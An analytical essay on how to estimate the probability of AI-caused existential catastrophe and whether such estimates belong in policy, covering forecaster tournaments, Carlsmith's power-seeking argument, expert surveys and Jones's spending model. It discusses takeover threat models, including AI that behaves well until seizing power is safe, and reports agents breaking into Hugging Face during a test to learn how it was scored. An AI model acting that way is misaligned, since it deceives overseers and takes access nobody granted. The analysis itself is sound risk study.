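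Scott Alexander tried another correction in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had raised their probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% in the previous year, and a proportional rise would take the superforecasters from 2.13% to about 5%. He doubted that they would move that far, since most of them had already expected AGI by 2100 and didn't think it would be so deadly. When the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, they mostly kept their old forecasts. A later project brought together 22 sceptical and worried forecasters. The Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%.

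The underestimates could also come from a tendency to expect things to continue much as before, which would leave people surprised by both fast progress and a catastrophe. If that were the whole explanation, the participants who did best on the short-run questions should have given higher estimates of the risk. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on any of the long-term risks. The 38 short-run questions covered much more than AI, so they are a weak test of this explanation, but they give no support to people who dismiss the low estimates as the work of bad forecasters.

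### Predicting other people

Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' answers, seemed to favour the low estimates. In both groups, participants who scored better gave lower risks. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting events, the right value of p could be well below 0.38%.

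The link between low estimates and high reciprocal scores has other possible explanations. Hadshar points out that superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and did no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may just know each other's views. People also tend to assume that others agree with them. A participant who believed in a 20% risk and assumed others did too would have scored badly in a group where most people gave less than 1%, even if 20% were correct. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated everyone else's worry, which fits this explanation well. Accuracy about real events showed no such link with low estimates, so the link with reciprocal scores is weak evidence for lowering p.

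### From months to decades

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two. Tetlock and his colleagues have been frank about the limits of that. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. (Some critics go further and argue that no record could ever validate a forecast of so rare an event.)

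Some of the skill probably carries over. Looking for base rates, distrusting vivid stories and admitting ignorance are useful however far ahead one is forecasting. But without feedback, forecasters can't find out which habits have stopped working. The rule that assumed no change did well on the 38 questions partly because many of them asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting the status quo, which is usually right, but their record won't show whether they can recognise the rare case in which things are about to change.

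The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

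## The case for using the higher estimates of safety specialists and pessimists

People who work full time on AI safety mostly put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, and a few put it above 70%. There are good reasons to consider their estimates. Many of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys have hardly thought about extinction, whereas safety specialists have spent years studying how an AI system might escape control and why attempts to stop it might fail. Some of them set out their reasoning step by step, so a critic can point to the step that looks wrong. Some also expected rapid progress when most other people didn't.

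The best evidence on that last point is the gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, gave such a result at least a 16% chance of happening by the end of 2025. In 2022, superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is also known for his foresight. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander praises the accuracy of Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2021 to 2025 and says that the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, correctly predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026. But *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, acknowledges that Alexander helped write it, so he isn't an independent judge.

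The specialists' good record in predicting the speed of AI progress is only indirect evidence about the danger, on which their record is more mixed. Alexander, who is worried about AI, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that people used to fear it would be impossible to teach an AI system the full complexity of human values. Language models seem to know those values well, although they may not act on them.

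### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

The most detailed calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people. He estimates the probability of each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier claims are true.

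| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive anyway | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
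| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fourth claims rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reason to seek money, computers and influence. Carlsmith contrasts a system that seeks such power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

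He gives the fifth claim only 40% because people would fight back. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might ban some kinds of system, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. But these responses could fail if AI capabilities improved too fast for anyone to learn from accidents, or if careful companies lost business to careless ones. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years, until seizing power was no longer risky.

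Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to his inputs can produce a change of that size. The product doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%. When he tried low-end and high-end probabilities for the claims, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

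The method lets people gather evidence on each claim separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's claims into narrower ones, such as whether AI systems will know when they are in training and whether they will develop goals that conflict with human ones. More recent evidence bears on the fourth and fifth claims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. So capable systems will sometimes take access nobody gave them in order to do better at a task. However, the damage was far below $1 trillion, and OpenAI contained the agents.

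Even with the steps set out, the overall probabilities given by outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will seek power at all. Some researchers have supported the claim that they will with theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, most goals favour actions that keep many options open. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, the claim could still be true, but it would rest on informal argument and on experiments with AI systems.

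### Whether many steps make the answer too low or too high

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him roughly an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and pessimists suspect that it also makes Carlsmith's figure too low.

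One cause is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier steps came true. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above even. Carlsmith mentions this difficulty himself. For AI, it's less obvious which way the correction goes. If AI systems had done $1 trillion of damage, safety measures would already have failed badly, which makes total loss of control more likely, but governments would also be thoroughly alarmed.

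People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, which has a large effect when an estimate multiplies six probabilities together. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% give 74%.

The same caution can also raise the estimate. Someone who thinks a step has a 1% chance but writes 10% to avoid sounding overconfident makes the combined estimate ten times too high. A detailed story can also make an unlikely outcome feel more likely than it is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that evidence for one step does not support the whole path, and they decline to give a probability. They also warn that blocking one route to disaster may leave others open.

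Carlsmith's total covers only catastrophes in which AI systems themselves take power. It leaves out wars over AI, engineered diseases and dictators who use AI to stay in power for ever. Alexander's figures suggest how much these could add. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems that humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If humanity isn't eliminated, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. Assuming that AI reaches this point and that systems wanting to eliminate humanity succeed, the total is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. Yet Alexander considers himself more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety.

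Nobody has measured these biases on questions about AI. Carlsmith's original 5% probably understates his own view of the total risk from AI, because he soon doubled it and because it omits other routes to catastrophe. Neither point gives someone who rejects a step in his argument a reason to accept a higher number.

### Shorter arguments for 10%, and for near certainty

The philosopher Toby Ord used only two steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, which he put at 1 in 10 in *The Precipice* (2020). He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he saw about a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would be built this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

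Both calculations therefore depend on whether very powerful AI arrives at all. Treating its arrival as certain, and changing nothing else, would raise Ord's figure to 20% and Carlsmith's original figure to about 8%. Rapid progress alone can't raise either figure to the levels the most pessimistic specialists give.

Ord's 10% also isn't quite a baseline risk (δ0), because he allowed for humanity taking the danger more seriously as it grew. He said his numbers would have been higher for business as usual. An analyst who uses 10% as the baseline and then subtracts the effect of new safety measures may count part of that effect twice.

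Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that listing the steps to disaster puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that disaster is the default and survival needs a special explanation. Engineers train AI systems rather than designing their motives, and training doesn't reliably produce the goals they intended. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, but humans invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly everything, to end up with goals that leave no room for people. They also expect it to win any conflict and humanity to get no second attempt.

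If most paths AI could take end in catastrophe, we can predict catastrophe without knowing which path it will take, just as we can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing how each molecule will move. But it is hard to show that most paths do end there. Carlsmith discusses a similar argument from human dominance over chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans developed, whereas people control much of how they build AI.

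Alexander describes one way the default might not hold. AI systems no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to work out how to control stronger ones, because companies could run millions of copies of them. This works only if systems good enough to do the research arrive before systems that humans can't stop, and only if they do the research honestly. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to work. They are nearly certain of catastrophe only if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so their overall probability of catastrophe also depends on whether governments prevent that.

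### Where the 75% comes from

The AI Futures Project's estimates are less extreme but still very high. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The group's 75% estimate comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal it published on 5 August 2026. Under the proposal, outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and governments could set a limit.

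The proposal illustrates how such a limit might work with a hypothetical example of what the assessors would find. They think companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way at 75%, and think the regulations could reduce it to about 40%. The group says that with three leading companies, this would mean an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

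The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. The 75% is also conditional on AI having already automated coding and on nobody slowing it down, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen and shouldn't be compared directly with the researchers' 5%. Even so, economists have begun to use it as an input to models of slowing AI. Gan (2026) does so in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, but also tests 25% and stresses that the results "are not estimates".

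### What surveys of the worried can show

Analysts can use surveys to avoid relying on one person's argument. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine were 70% or more.

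The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include nuclear war and other threats. Respondents also didn't all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Most respondents gave high probabilities, but on average they leaned slightly towards spending less of the field's existing effort on the danger of AI takeover. They wanted much more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

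Selection alone could produce a median of 25%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about half of the researchers who put the risk at 10% or more put it at 25% or more, so that group's median was about 25%. If people entering AI safety were a random sample of that group, their median would roughly match the summit's even if they then learned nothing from their work.

People may also join the field because studying the arguments convinced them, in which case their worry reflects knowledge. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. An analyst who suspects selection can use a lower number, but it would have to be far lower to change some recommendations. The safety programme in the opening example costs $1,000 per person and is worth $25,000 at a probability of 25%. At 2.5%, it is still worth $2,500.

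Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent competition record, is a useful comparison because its members didn't earn their reputation in AI safety. In September 2022 it estimated a 25% chance that AI systems would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The median superforecaster in that year's tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. These figures measure different events, since a takeover needn't kill everyone, but the large gap suggests that forecasting skill doesn't by itself lead to a low estimate. Samotsvety has selection effects too, since several of its members had close ties to effective altruism.

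These estimates also share people and assumptions. Eli Lifland belongs to Samotsvety and co-wrote the AI Futures Project's proposal. Carlsmith takes his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord and cites Yudkowsky's early work. Nearly all the estimates depend on the assumption that capable AI systems with the wrong goals would tend to seek power. If that assumption is wrong, most of the estimates are too high, so five estimates between 10% and 25% are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

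### Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's estimates are harder to explain by the tendency of people already worried about AI to go into safety work. Both helped invent the methods behind modern AI and began to warn publicly about extinction only in 2023, late in their careers. Bengio told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Hinton told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years was 10% to 20%.

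Hinton has already adjusted his public estimate to account for other people's views. In a 2024 talk, he said that his own view was above 50%, but that he gave 10% to 20% because people he respected were less worried. An analyst who averages his public estimate with theirs therefore counts their opinions twice. Elon Musk gave the same range in March 2024 and said that he probably agreed with Hinton, so his estimate adds almost no new information.

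Other company heads have given figures or warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Both descriptions cover much more than extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", but he didn't say how likely it was.

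Company heads see unreleased systems and know their companies' plans, but they also gain or lose from what they say. A high figure makes the product sound powerful and may encourage regulation that only large companies can afford. A low figure reassures investors, customers and regulators. Since either motive could dominate, an analyst can't correct for bias just by raising or lowering the number. None of the company heads has published a calculation like Carlsmith's that others could check.

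In summer 2026 more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. Many of them probably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable, so the letter is better evidence of worry than a number given in an interview. But an analyst can't get a value of p from it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declined to give one when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in July 2025. He said the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible, but that a number would imply a precision nobody has.

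## The case against using any such probability in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI, because cost-benefit analysis can turn a guess into a drastic recommendation. The $1,000 safety programme in the opening example breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1% but is worth only $10 if it is 0.01%, and they think nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. They accept that academics may still make such forecasts and that companies may find them helpful.

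### Why the estimates are guesses

A forecaster might convince a sceptic with records of similar events, a reliable theory, or a history of good predictions. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

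Even plentiful records might not make an extinction estimate reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses the example of terrorism, where researchers have the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks, which follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the death of the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But this assumes that a pattern that holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls continues over a further ten-million-fold range, and a slight bend in the curve could make the answer 1,000 times smaller.

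For asteroids, theory can fill this gap. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct figure wouldn't help estimate the chance of losing control. Carlsmith sets out his argument as a six-step deduction, but he assigns the probability of each step by his own judgement.

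The only remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, well-informed people gave estimates of the extinction risk that differed more than a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

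titotal suggests several reasons for such wide disagreement. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can rule out ten people and a trillion, but the probability of a rare event has no obvious lower limit. People also try to be humble and end up overestimating. Asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt in the next 50 years, a person who knows nothing about volcanoes may say 5% to avoid sounding overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. And once a prominent thinker has guessed 5% for some new danger, others may settle near it until 5% looks like the moderate position. Not all the biases on titotal's list push estimates up. The tendency to expect the future to resemble the present pushes them down.

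Other risks that governments take seriously share some of these problems. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, gives the example of nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is a harder case but calls this mostly a difference of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, so the two sides disagree about how uncertain a forecast can be before it becomes useless.

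### What forecasting records can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether to trust their judgement about rare events, because overestimating the probability of such events barely worsens a forecaster's score under the usual rules. One such rule, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and more negative scores are worse. Another, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and higher scores are worse.

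| Forecast | Log score if the event doesn't happen | Log score if it does | Brier score if it doesn't | Brier score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million will almost always lose only 0.01 points under the log score, or 0.0001 under the Brier score. A forecaster who says one in a million when the true chance is 1% will lose 13.8 log points instead of 4.6 if the event happens, and one who says 0% will lose infinitely many.

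Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. This makes G's average score worse by something on the order of 0.0001 under the log score and 0.000001 under the Brier score. Luck affects both forecasters' averages far more, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

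These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and one of them may get an easier set. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. A direct check needs far fewer. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". But the check requires hundreds of rare events that resolve soon, and it would show only how well someone judges rare events in general. As they point out, a good record of forecasting elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

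They also argue that, because the penalties are so lopsided, a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of their range. A footnote specifies that scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean of their range, which may be well above the median. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10% has a median of 0.1% but does best by answering 3.4%, the mean. The mean is the right input for an expected loss, which averages over all the possibilities, even though it may look inflated.

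For its forecasts to 2100, the tournament instead scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future participants can start from the published medians, so their answers may converge without any new evidence. If governments must use a number, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have outperformed specialists in the past. The tournament's short-run results, published later, showed no such advantage.

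Molly Hickman, who has worked for both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that probabilities make people accountable. Stating a number lets everyone see later who was wrong, which is harder with words such as "negligible" that mean different things to different readers. Numbers also show how opinion changes. The Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

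Hickman would judge forecasters by their record on short-run questions about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones is useful. But that record may be a poor guide to the danger, since forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. Probabilities can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

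### What a government owes the people it restricts

A rough estimate may be good enough for a private decision, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard. They appeal to the liberal principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, has to justify the restriction to the companies and users who lose out. If the minister relies on a forecaster's 10% probability of catastrophe, the justification depends on the forecaster's reasons for that figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster has reasons that a sceptic would need to accept.

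*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, repeats the argument against using such probabilities in policy. It adds that the other inputs to a cost-benefit analysis are no better known, since nobody can reliably say what benefits a restriction would sacrifice, or even whether it would make a catastrophe less likely.

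However, unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is small. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander mocks the argument that because nobody can predict how AI will go, it will be fine. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had proved that the virus would spread as well outside China as it had inside.

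Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, and they don't claim that uncertainty makes AI safe. But they tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that people who consider the risk unknowable can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The 2025 essay gives reasons for the claim, for instance that restrictions would leave many products dependent on the same few models and so exposed to the same flaws. These arguments are sensible, but they rest on judgement, as the forecasts do.

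A government that refuses to state a probability may still act as if it had one. If it accepts the opening example's figures for the programme's cost and effect and for the value of a life, but rejects the programme, it acts as if it put the risk below 1%, the threshold that a break-even analysis would make explicit. Restrictions on freedom can be different. A state that refuses to imprison people without trial is following a rule about what it may do, not an estimate of how many of them are dangerous, and it could refuse to ban AI development on the same grounds. That defence doesn't work for spending, which restricts people only through the taxes it requires. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more public money for research on AI's risks, and it is hard to decide how much without some idea of how large the risks are.

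### Who bears the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss several biases that could raise estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe and deliberately leave out those that could lower them. They explain that only high estimates are used to call for limits on freedom, and that people who use them this way must defend them.

This is a reasonable rule for activities that endanger only those who choose them. But if an AI system might escape control and kill bystanders, the bystanders can also demand reasons that they couldn't reasonably reject, and the fact that nobody can measure the danger is not such a reason. Regulators already require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it.

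The AI Futures Project also questions whether Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard consistently. The two treat the erosion of social trust as a serious risk of AI, although nobody has a precise model of that either. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that they argue only against aggressive safety laws, not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. That is a good defence for existing harms that people can document, but a weaker one for predictions about social trust.

 

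Kapoor and Narayanan's latest version of the argument is less absolute. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't yet occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and they argue that it needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted and regard US export controls on chips as a modest step.

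The point about responsibility applies to misuse, where the company that builds a useful tool isn't the terrorist who abuses it, but not to loss of control, where the company that built the system would be directly responsible. If a larger restriction needs a stronger justification, a more likely harm should help justify it, and judging that requires at least a rough probability. People who want restrictions have more to prove, but companies and governments that want to go ahead also have to justify doing so.

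### Policies meant to hold at any probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend funding research on risks, hiring technical experts, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. The institute's 2026 essay adds better screening of synthetic biology orders and AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would help against ordinary criminals and terrorists even if AI never threatened humanity.

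People with very different views of the risk support such policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three *AI 2027* authors, including Kokotajlo, who had put the risk at 70%. They all favour transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

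Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other recommendations do depend on the probability. They favour open models and more competition, but admit that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Their case against restrictions is that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rivals can match the leading models within months. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy or bans for long-term protection, but it is less persuasive against a short delay that gives defenders time to prepare. The 2026 essay accepts that testing models before release could provide that time.

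Policies that help at any probability of catastrophe may also be far too weak if the probability is high. Whistleblower protection is worth having whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%, but someone who believed it was 50% would want much more. The safety programme in the opening example is not worth having when the risk is negligible. But if a government rejected it on those grounds and the true risk were 50%, it would give up benefits worth 50 times the programme's cost.

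## How recommended spending changes with the probability

Jones's 2025 model gives the most detailed estimate of how recommended spending on mitigation changes with the probability of catastrophe. At a baseline risk of 1%, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Below a threshold probability it is zero, and well above that threshold even a much higher probability raises it only moderately. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.24%, but the calculation seems to count only one of the ten years of spending as a cost. Counting all ten raises the threshold to about 2.4%, which is above the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and below the researchers' 5%.

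### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones compares AI risk to the Covid pandemic, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid, so he suggests that spending a similar share of GDP could be worthwhile. He admits that the analogy has many limitations and that there is little reason to think 4% was the optimal amount.

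The comparison supports much less spending than the value of a statistical life does. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, whereas 4% of GDP is about $3,400. The 0.3% also counts people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't show how many deaths the 4% prevented. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone, so other countries may let it pay, or even speed up their own AI development.

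### The household's choice

The model describes a typical American who cares only about her own life. She lives through a ten-year period, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. She divides her income, y, between consumption and safety spending, x, and chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is her satisfaction from what she consumes now, δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe if everyone spends x, and V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives. The factor β discounts the future by about 1% a year.

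The probability of catastrophe falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−αx)

Jones assumes that spending can remove at most a share φ of the baseline risk, δ0, and sets φ at one half. He sets α, which determines how quickly spending reduces the risk, by assuming that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk (he calls this fraction ξ). Spending one year's GDP would therefore cut a 1% risk to 0.75%, spending a second would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount could cut it below 0.5%.

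She should go on spending until one more dollar would be worth as much to her in consumption as in safety:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the risk which that dollar removes, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. With income set to 1 and the utility curvature, γ, set to 2, this becomes

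e^(αs) = αφδ0 × βV × (1 − s)²

Only the numbers are missing. For a period of ten years, α is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, or 6.93. The discounted value of the life she stands to lose, βV, is the figure of about 120 years' consumption given earlier, or 122 before rounding. Multiplying 6.93 by ½ and by 122 gives 423, so the whole model reduces to

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ0 × (1 − s)²

As spending rises, the left side grows because each dollar removes less risk than the one before, and the right side shrinks because each remaining dollar of consumption becomes more valuable. At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 423 times the baseline risk, δ0. The first dollar therefore isn't worth spending if 423 × δ0 is less than 1, which happens when the baseline risk is below 0.24%.

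### Why Jones uses 1%

Jones calls 1% a reasonable benchmark for the next two decades and his range of 0 to 2% relatively conservative, but he doesn't derive either from the researchers' 5% or 10%. In his August 2025 slides, he puts the 5% median next to Covid's 0.3% but still uses 1% in the model.

The 1% assumption is useful because, if it justifies large spending, people who believe the risk is 5% or 10% should support that spending too. Using a lower figure than most published estimates is also reasonable, because they cover a century or more and the model needs a risk for roughly the next decade. But 1% is conservative only compared with the researchers' estimates. It is more than twice the superforecasters' figure for the whole period to 2100, and more than thirty times their 0.03% for extinction by 2050.

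### What the model recommends

At baseline risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, recommended spending in the model is 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% of GDP a year. Jones also varies the other inputs one at a time. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $10 million gives 8.3%, the same as halving the risk from 1% to 0.5%, because the model multiplies the two numbers. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, recommended spending falls to 12.5%, since less money is enough to remove most of the risk. If it removes only 20%, recommended spending also falls, to 7.2%, because the money reduces risk too little to justify spending more.

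Jones ran 10 million simulations to allow for uncertainty about these inputs, drawing a random value for every input each time. The value of a life, for example, ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

| Simulations | Mean share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk between 0 and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |
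| Risk between 0 and 2%, counting one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |

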